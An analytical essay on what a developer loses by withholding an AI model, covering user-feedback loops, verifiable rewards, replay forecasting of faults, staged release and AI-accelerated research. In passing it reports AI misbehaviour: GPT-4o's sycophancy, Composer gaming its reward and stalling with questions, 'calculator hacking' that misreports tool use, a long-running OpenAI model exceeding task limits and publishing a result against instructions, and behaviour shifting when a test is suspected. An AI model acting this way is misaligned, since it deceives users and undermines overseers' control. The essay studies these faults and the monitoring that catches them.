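Data-enabled learning is economists' term for the way a product improves as its maker collects customers' data. The better product then attracts more users, who provide more data. *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models two competing firms whose products improve this way. A firm's advantage depends on how much data each firm starts with and how much each additional batch improves the product. If more data soon adds little, a rival with far fewer users can come close to the leader's quality. The paper also distinguishes learning across users, in which one customer's data improve the product for everybody, from learning about a particular user, which improves it for that person and gives them a reason to stay. Learning across users matters more for a developer's next general model.

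A simple curve shows what diminishing returns would mean for withholding. Let E be the part of a model's error that user data can reduce, and n the number of useful records:

E = A × n^(−0.1)

Suppose a model's error is A × D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of data, A is a constant, and the exponent is an illustration, not a measured value. Ten times as much data then cuts the error by about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79. Doubling the data cuts the error by about 7%, and halving the error takes roughly a thousand times as much data.

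Suppose a developer normally collects a year of records before training its next model, but misses three months of them because it withheld a release. With 75% of the data, its error would be about 3% higher (0.75^(−0.1) ≈ 1.03). This assumes that records from older models are as useful as records from newer ones. If the older models' records were worthless, the developer might have a thousand records from trusted partners instead of the million a release would have given it, and its error would be twice as high. How much an old model's records help a new one therefore matters more than the length of the delay.

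The same curve indicates how much the loop amplifies a gain in users. Suppose that a 1% cut in error brings in k% more users, and that data grow in proportion to users. If a firm's user base grows by some factor for an unrelated reason, such as a better advertising campaign, the loop raises that factor to the power 1/(1 − 0.1k). With k = 2, an initial 10% gain in users becomes about 13%. The lead grows without limit only if a 1% cut in error attracts at least 10% more users. With returns that diminish this fast, a few months without new data would not normally start a runaway loss of users.

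### What click data is worth to a search engine

Search engines have long used people's clicks to improve their results, and economists have measured how much this helps. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of user data it received. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's non-personalised ones. The overall quality gap between small and large engines came from less common searches. More click data therefore stops improving results sooner for popular searches than for rare ones.

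Better data may still not attract many users. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment with desktop search users in the United States. They paid some Google users to try Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep using it. Many people had evidently underrated Bing or not thought much about it. The researchers concluded that giving Microsoft access to Google's click and query data might have only a limited effect on market shares. In search, then, the step of the loop from a better product to more users seems to be weak.

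Language models differ from search engines in ways that make user data less valuable in some respects and more valuable in others.

- A click applies to a web page that will probably still exist tomorrow, whereas ratings of a chatbot's replies go out of date when the model changes.
- A search engine learns a good deal about each query separately. A language model can generalise, so a correction to one tenant's letter may improve letters to employers and banks as well. Rare requests may then need fewer records of their own.
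- Language-model developers can practise on tasks with verifiable rewards, whereas no program can check whether a page was what a searcher had in mind.
- A long session with an AI agent can reveal whether a whole project succeeded, which is much more than a click reveals. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks.

The pattern for rare searches, where extra data helps most, probably applies best to AI models. The first few thousand sessions in which engineers try a job that no earlier model could do might help improve the next model much more than another million requests for a polite email, which would add little to what a large developer already has.

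### When users' approval makes a model worse

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and restored an earlier version.

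In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that while adjusting the model's personality it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the update had "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", namely the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI still considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings were probably not the only cause, since OpenAI thought that other changes in the update, including better use of memory and fresher data, might also have contributed.

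A small example shows how an added signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 2.0 points and a flattering one 1.5, while the users' ratings are worth 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the frank reply wins by 2.1 to 1.95. If the weight is 1, the flattering reply wins by 2.4 to 2.2. The ratings haven't changed, and neither has the main reward, but training now favours flattery. (The numbers are invented.)

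OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. Its offline tests missed the problem, and its testers had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because live tests with users had gone well. Those results were weak evidence, because the tests measured much the same short-term approval that the training had aimed for. OpenAI also had experience with this process, since the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had been through five major updates, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models.

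Approval is an even worse guide when users can't see whether the model has done the job. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated this with very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion weights) that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts a separate judge had accepted. In a simulated shop, one judge misclassified polite remarks from customers who had given up as satisfaction, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. In simulated customer service, customers saw the conversation but not the company's records. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

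A larger model might not collapse so easily, and real customers may be less polite than simulated ones. But a model can't learn from a user's reaction what the user didn't know. More ratings reduce random noise but don't correct errors caused by gaps in users' knowledge, so as ratings accumulate, performance can level off well before the model is good, or even decline.

Developers can repair some of this damage once they see it. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward. Each fix took staff time, which reduces the net benefit of live feedback.

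### The missing comparison

To measure how much user data improves capability, a frontier developer would need to post-train two copies of the same pretrained model with equal computing power, one using user data and the other using paid annotators, synthetic tasks and verifiable rewards. It would then need to compare them on difficult tasks as well as on users' ratings. None of the experiments above does this with a frontier model.

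Meta's experiment comes closest to the full comparison, because its three versions differed only in how much weight they gave to users' heart reactions. But the version that gave hearts no weight was also trained on real user requests to Meta, so the experiment measures the value of one kind of reaction, not of user data as a whole. The study by Liu and colleagues has a reasonable control but uses models with 7 billion parameters, and Cursor's live tests compare new versions of a product with old ones. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has run the full comparison, it would have commercial reasons to keep the result private.

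Even that comparison would overstate what the developer loses by withholding the model, because it leaves out the records that still come in from the previous model. Isolating that loss would require a third copy, trained only on the older model's records. The WildChat experiments suggest that this copy would recover part of the benefit, but they used small models and conversations mostly about everyday requests. They provide little evidence about long professional tasks that the older model couldn't do, where a new model's records are hardest to replace.

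## What a developer can learn without general release, and what it misses

Even a developer that releases every model needs training signals that don't come from users. User ratings are noisy, consent rules keep most business work out of the training data, and the public can't rate a model that is still in training. The substitutes for user feedback work just as well for a model that is never released. They are most effective at raising capability and least effective at revealing rare faults.

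### Tasks that a program can score

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed in January 2025 how much a model can learn without anyone judging its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek post-trained entirely by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against a set of tests, and gave a reward r. The training software then compared each reward with the rest of its group:

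A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. This example leaves out DeepSeek's additional reward for following a set format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of problems that its model solves sometimes but not always.

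R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in this way. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a far larger gain in capability than in any of the experiments with user data. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model remained weak at writing and open-ended questions, which no program could score.

Developers have since moved from exam problems to working environments, where a model can open files, run programs and see the results. *GLM-5* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes more than 10,000 coding environments that the company built from real problem reports and the changes that fixed them. The environments cover thousands of software projects in nine programming languages. The reports came from users of other people's software, so a developer can collect realistic tasks like these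 without having any customers.

Language models can also build the environments. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), an automatic system generated, repaired and checked tasks for AI agents until 100 had passed. Each run used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens, or under 30,000 per accepted task, even though the system discarded about half of the tasks it set up. At that rate, the supply of simple practice tasks depends mostly on inference compute.

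Verifiable rewards fail when the test is a poor measure of the work. A test can be so loose that it rewards tricks, or so strict that it penalises sound work its writer didn't anticipate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, distinguishes rewards based on comparing an answer with a reference from rewards based on the result of running it. One coding method it describes scores a repair by its similarity to the recorded fix, so a different repair that works equally well could lose points.

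Running the code avoids that problem but still requires good tests. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi audited its MiMo-V2.6 model's tests for false passes and false failures, and checked that they matched the instructions and gave the same work the same score each time. These audits take effort, but a developer can do them without public users.

### Feedback from other models

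To train the finished version of R1, DeepSeek needed scores for work that a program couldn't check. It used an earlier model, V3, to choose the better reply in each pair. V3 judged each pair four times, with the replies in random order, because model judges can favour whichever reply comes first. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts, kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and made sure the winning replies were about as long as the losing ones overall. It then trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs.

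Some of the questions in those pairs came from users who had agreed to share their data, and the rest came from public collections. The users supplied questions but did not judge the answers. A developer that withholds its newest model can likewise use questions that people put to its older products.

The verdicts are less reliable than test results. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. More steps with these scores could lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to raise its score without giving better replies.

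By 2026 DeepSeek had dropped the separate reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that for tasks that are hard to verify, the model in training grades attempts against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small set of human annotations. A model that grades its own work may overlook the same flaws it overlooked when answering. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model judge often preferred the reply that had left the user's complaint unresolved. Written criteria also help only with qualities that someone has thought to include.

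A strong model can also write training examples for a weaker one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi used data from its large model to train a model with 9 billion weights, whose score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 32.0 to 44.6. A developer could distil a model it is withholding into a smaller one and sell that, so withholding would slow its product progress less. The developer might also learn more about the withheld model from customers' reactions to the smaller one than from reactions to an older product, since the smaller model would behave more like the withheld one.

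### Paid experts and artificial workplaces

An expert can judge things that most users can't, such as whether the tenant's letter cites the right law. But experts are expensive, and building a realistic task by hand takes a lot of engineering. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese company Tencent, describes a way to get more out of each expert.

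The expert describes a procedure once. A teacher might explain how to test pupils on a unit, group their mistakes and write explanations for each group. Software then searches the web for real files that fit the procedure, arranges them in a workspace and extracts facts that it can check. It uses these facts to write a task, a hidden solution plan and about 22 scoring criteria. A program checks some of the criteria, and a language model judges the others. The same description can produce many tasks with different files. The researchers made 16,665 tasks in 40 professional fields, with an average of 42 files per task.

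The researchers trained two models on recordings of agents doing these tasks. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, a model that had only been pretrained improved from 45.5 to 73.6. That gain overstates what the tasks would add for a frontier developer, because almost any competent post-training would have helped such a model. The other model, which had already been post-trained, improved from 79.4 to 82.4. Claude Opus 5 scored 91.0 on the same test. The trained model scored roughly 40% higher when the researchers selected recordings by the average of the program's score and the language model's than when they used either score alone.

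Some of the learning was specific to the practice environment. The researchers recorded attempts in two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, and trained a model on each set. On a benchmark run in Claude Code, the model trained on Claude Code recordings scored 24.2 and the model trained on OpenClaw recordings scored 16.1. On a benchmark run in OpenClaw, the OpenClaw-trained model scored 6.2 points higher than the other. If changing the software around a model lowers its score that much, moving it from an artificial office to a real one could reduce its performance even more.

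An artificial task also has a fixed goal. A real client may leave out the most important file, change the deadline or reject a report that meets every stated requirement. Experts can write such complications into a task, but only those they think of. Even so, expert-written tasks can cover long professional work, for which business customers rarely share their data. A developer that can afford enough experts may therefore lose little in this area by withholding a model.

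### The developer's own staff

Employees can use a withheld model for real work and give feedback on it, while customers' feedback is about older products. The developer can also keep complete records of employees' use, ask them follow-up questions and avoid most of the consent problems that come with customers' data.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside OpenAI, the model sometimes ignored the limits of its task in ways the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew staff access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions and added software that monitors whole sessions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and, in several weeks of further use, saw no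 serious case of the model getting round the safeguards.

Staff use also prepared GPT-6 Astra for release. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI based the monitoring system it launched for customers on the one it had been running internally. OpenAI learned this much from staff use alone, which suggests that a developer can find many of the common failures in long tasks before it has any customers.

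An AI company's staff are unrepresentative of the public, however. They write a lot of code, know roughly what a model can do and word their requests accordingly. Few of them will ask it about a boiler dispute or a child's rash, or try to use it for fraud. There are also far fewer staff than customers, so staff produce less data on everything except programming and research.

### Customers of the older models

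Customers keep producing records with the models already on sale while the newest one is withheld. These records are the largest substitute by volume, and they also cover the boiler disputes and the rashes.

OpenAI has measured how well such conversations can stand in for those a new model would have. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method the company uses to forecast a model's faults. Suppose a tenant has asked GPT-5.2 for a friendlier letter. OpenAI's software removes identifying details and everything after that request. The unreleased GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of fault, such as sexual content or false claims about finished work. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for the new model. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same check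 on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, API traffic, Codex sessions and chats with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. For faults whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, cover only some of these faults. For the faults they cover, replay was right 92% of the time and the existing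 tests were right 54% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried a much simpler method, which was to assume that every fault would be as common as it had been in the previous model. This did about as well as replay overall. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of fault, but not on average. It was closer for eight of the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine that had changed less, where assuming no change was already fairly accurate.

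Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Replay did better in a retrospective test, where it revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the earlier model in which the behaviour first appeared.

For a developer deciding whether to withhold a model, the cause of these errors matters more than their size. The forecast could be wrong because GPT-5.2's users made different requests from GPT-5.4's, or because the test setup differed from the live product. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer both sets of requests in the same test setup. They concluded that with a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The biggest errors therefore came mostly from differences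 between the test setup and the live product. For an update of this size, the older model's requests were a close substitute for the newer model's.

Replaying recent requests gives more accurate estimates than replaying old ones. The researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. Some of that difference reflects who took part in WildChat rather than the age of the conversations, but a developer with products on sale still has a constant supply of new requests.

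Williams and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for a model with substantially new abilities, because people would use it differently. That is also the kind of model a developer is most likely to withhold.

Replay also stops after one reply, because the tenant isn't there to respond to the new letter. OpenAI looks for conversations in which a user's mood worsened and has AI judges work out whether the model caused it. This can reveal faults that nobody was looking for, but it only works if a person has read the model's reply.

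Agents are harder to replay than chats, since a single session may involve hundreds of actions that depend on files and outside services. An unreleased model that repeated those actions on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial with about 120,000 staff coding sessions, a judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% once the simulator could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

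Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 staff coding tasks with it and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. A model may behave better when its reasoning treats the task as a test. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the improvement looks real even if the exact rates don't carry over to normal use.

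### Faults that are too rare to appear

None of these methods can rule out a fault that is rarer than the tests are numerous. Suppose that a fault occurs in a proportion p of conversations. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 30,000 tests without a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, which would mean 100,000 faults in a billion conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* to show that a fault with a rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

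| Tests without a fault | 95% upper bound on the rate | Faults this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 54,218 | about 1 in 18,000 | about 55,000 |
| 1.3 million | about 1 in 430,000 | about 2,300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The second row is the size of the Astra replay, which produced no flags at the highest severity level, the one for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. That is good news, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in 18,000. The third row matches the total number of conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed.

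These bounds hold only if the checker catches every fault. If it catches only half, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n. OpenAI says its replay method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

A developer can estimate the rate of rare faults better by testing risky conversations more often than they occur in normal use. If it samples conversations about medicines at 100 times their natural frequency, it can count each fault there as a hundredth of a fault when it estimates the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future work. It helps with rare faults only if the developer has some idea where they are likely to be.

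### Faults that depend on who is using the model

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble public use. Let a be the share of public conversations of a kind that never occurs in the tests. The overall rate of a fault is then:

R = (1 − a) × r(tested kinds) + a × r(absent kind)

More tests narrow the estimate of the first rate but provide no information about the second. Suppose one public conversation in 10,000 involves a particular accounting program, and the model corrupts the records in 20% of them. In a billion conversations, it would corrupt 20,000 sets of accounts. If nobody on the staff uses the program and the older models couldn't connect to it, the developer could run any number of internal tests without seeing the fault.

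Sheahan and Carroll found an example of this gap. Forecasts from WildChat were reasonably good for ordinary conversational faults, but for six kinds of fault associated with agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large. WildChat consists mostly of short chats from a time when people rarely used chatbots as agents. Increasing the sample from 100,000 conversations to a million would have made those forecasts more precise but not much more accurate.

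Attackers are the hardest users to represent because they don't act at random. If a forbidden request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through on each attempt, an ordinary user will probably never get one through. Someone whose software makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the wording that worked. Developers hire testers to attack their models before release, but outsiders have more time and more varied motives.

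Rare faults matter more for safety than for the pace of progress. A developer learns little about how capable its next model will be from a fault that affects one conversation in ten million, and training the fault away may not raise any benchmark score. Such a fault can still slow the developer if it is serious enough to halt work, as happened when OpenAI withdrew staff access to its long-running model. Reliability in unusual uses is also a large part of product progress, and the substitutes for general release are weakest there.

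### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI uses these limits to argue for iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and applying the lessons from each step before taking the next. In its account of the long-running model, OpenAI reasons that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that test conditions never quite match real ones. It concludes that a developer should start with limited access, monitor the model closely, be ready to withdraw it, and turn each failure into a new test or safeguard before giving more people access.

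OpenAI has also argued that gradual release helps society learn to use and regulate AI. Companies learn which work they can hand over to AI, schools and courts adjust their rules, and governments see what they may need to regulate while the systems are still fairly weak. If a developer withheld several generations of models and then released the latest, everyone would have to adapt all at once. Most of this benefit goes to the public, so its effect on the developer's speed is indirect. For instance, customers who have reorganised their work around one model may get more out of the next, and a government that has had time to prepare may be less likely to halt a release.

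One objection is that withdrawing a model doesn't undo its effects. OpenAI restored an older GPT-4o within days of discovering that the update was sycophantic, but people had already followed its advice. In a harmless example, the long-running model published a research result on a public website despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other researchers had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries in the same contest built on it. If the model had published instructions for a weapon, learning from the mistake would hardly have made up for the harm. For harms of that kind, iterative deployment works only if the early steps are so limited that the worst failure is tolerable.

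A second objection is that limited tests may teach most of the same lessons. OpenAI's own example supports this, since its staff found the failures without a public release. A trial with selected partners that produces a million conversations also has a 95% chance of revealing any given fault that occurs more than three times in a million, provided that the partners use the model much as the public would. The faults it misses will each affect very few people. How much more general release would teach then depends on how serious those rare faults are. Clumsy phrasing isn't serious, but help with a cyberattack may well be both rare and serious, because few people ask for it and one success can do great damage.

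The forum post *Staged release* questions whether even gradual release adds much when each model is only slightly better than the last and the developer's other checks are good. It says releasing in stages matters more if the developer is bad at assessing risks beforehand, or if small gains in capability could make catastrophic misuse possible. The second exception has become harder to dismiss since OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level.

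Both exceptions are reasons to begin with a few users, but they don't show that general release must follow soon. Still, a developer that never extends access beyond those users accumulates untested uses. If it withholds one model and releases the next a year later, the public will try everything that either model made possible, and the developer will discover two generations of unfamiliar faults at once. It may then need some of the time it saved by not dealing with the first model's customers to repair the second model.

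## Using an unreleased model for the developer's own research

A developer's staff can use a withheld model to help build the next one, which affects capability progress. They can also use it to train smaller models that the company sells, which affects product progress.

### The work that models do inside a developer

Building a frontier model takes a lot of ordinary labour, such as writing the training code, setting up experiments, finding out why one crashed, preparing training data and grading the results. Models now do some of each of these tasks. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's November 2026 filing for its stock-market listing mentions using models to run experiments, generate and process training data, automate evaluations, and write and review code. A stronger model also improves the substitutes for user feedback,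 because it can write harder practice tasks and grade work that an older model would misjudge.

In April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, exceeded its monthly staff costs (excluding pay in shares) for the first time. The value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. List prices probably overstate what this use costs Anthropic, but they don't affect the trend much.

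OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. For each eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days. An agent's hour isn't worth the same as a researcher's, so the added agent time wasn't equivalent to quadrupling OpenAI's research staff.

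OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and most of it fell in the middle phases. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few people came. High-level planning was still a tiny share of agents' output.

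### What "leads" and "research intern" mean

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype index that uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explain the main levels:

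| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Not reported |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 90% at this level or above |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with nobody involved | None |

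Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and documents. The index measures how the company divides up its work, so a 26% share doesn't mean research goes 26% faster. The share could also rise because Claude does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, such as running ten minor variants of an experiment instead of two. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform and, according to thezvi, roughly 5,300 employees, so its staff can't be supervising each agent closely.

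OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. In the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was unclear.

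Some evidence suggests that models are improving at research judgement too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

All these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. OpenAI warns that its overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures for code and agent use. In August, for instance, it ran more experiments per researcher than in any month since its records began in January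 2025, but it also had far more computing power by then.

### Why faster tasks don't speed up the whole project equally

Suppose AI triples the speed of tasks that used to take 40% of research time, such as coding, and leaves the other 60% unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 60 days for the unchanged part and 40/3, or about 13, for the rest. It finishes in about 73 days, so the whole project goes about 1.36 times as fast. If f is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

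overall speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers first used to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. It assumes that the parts are done one after another and that the work doesn't change.

| Share of research time that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
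| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

Even if AI did the first 40% of the work instantly, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast. A developer in that position gains more by extending AI to other parts of the work than by making its coding tools even faster.

Anthropic has met this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint. According to the company's stock-market filing, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the models certainly didn't improve 45 times as fast.

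The computing power needed for experiments is another constraint, because a training run that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them however quickly an agent wrote the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Agents can help by choosing better experiments or catching bugs before a run starts, but if they mainly produce more ideas to test, the queue for chips gets longer.

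### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best outside estimate so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic let METR see internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interview its researchers. In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

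METR estimated that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 had been 1.9 times its earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the increase, and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives that result if AI triples the speed of about 60% of the work, which is at least plausible for a company where Claude writes most of the code. In informal Slack polls, some employees thought that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but they were probably thinking of the tasks that went well.

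METR's estimate is much better evidence than a count of agents, because it concerns how quickly the models themselves improved. It could still be too high. Anthropic's own benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, which are the ones models improve on most easily. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that others could learn from the details how to go faster.

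Anthropic was more cautious. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company found no sustained doubling of its pace. This doesn't quite contradict METR, whose interval includes speed-ups well below twofold and whose review ran until the end of October. A company can also double its pace for a few months without sustaining it. On either account, Anthropic sped up while selling models to millions of people, so a developer doesn't need to withhold its models to get most of the benefit of using them in its own research.

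### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

In its filing, Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and claims that the computing power it uses internally compounds these gains. If the loop were strong enough, a brief head start could keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists and AI researchers, calculate how strong the loop would have to be for that to happen.

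They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If developers can reach last year's level with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. Better efficiency produces more capable models, which add to research effort, which in turn raises efficiency. Progress then accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

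The first term, the return to research, is about 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimates the third term at 6.5. The middle term then has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's researchers would have had to become more than about 15% more productive by switching.

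To see where the threshold comes from, suppose efficiency triples. Capability then rises by 6.5 × ln 3, or about seven points. For efficiency to triple again in the same time, research effort has to triple too, because new improvements become harder to find. If the company hires nobody and buys no chips, all the extra effort has to come from the better models, so a seven-point gain in capability has to triple research effort.

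The evidence suggests that they are worth less. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, seven points multiply research effort by about 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the true multiplier may be below 1.9.

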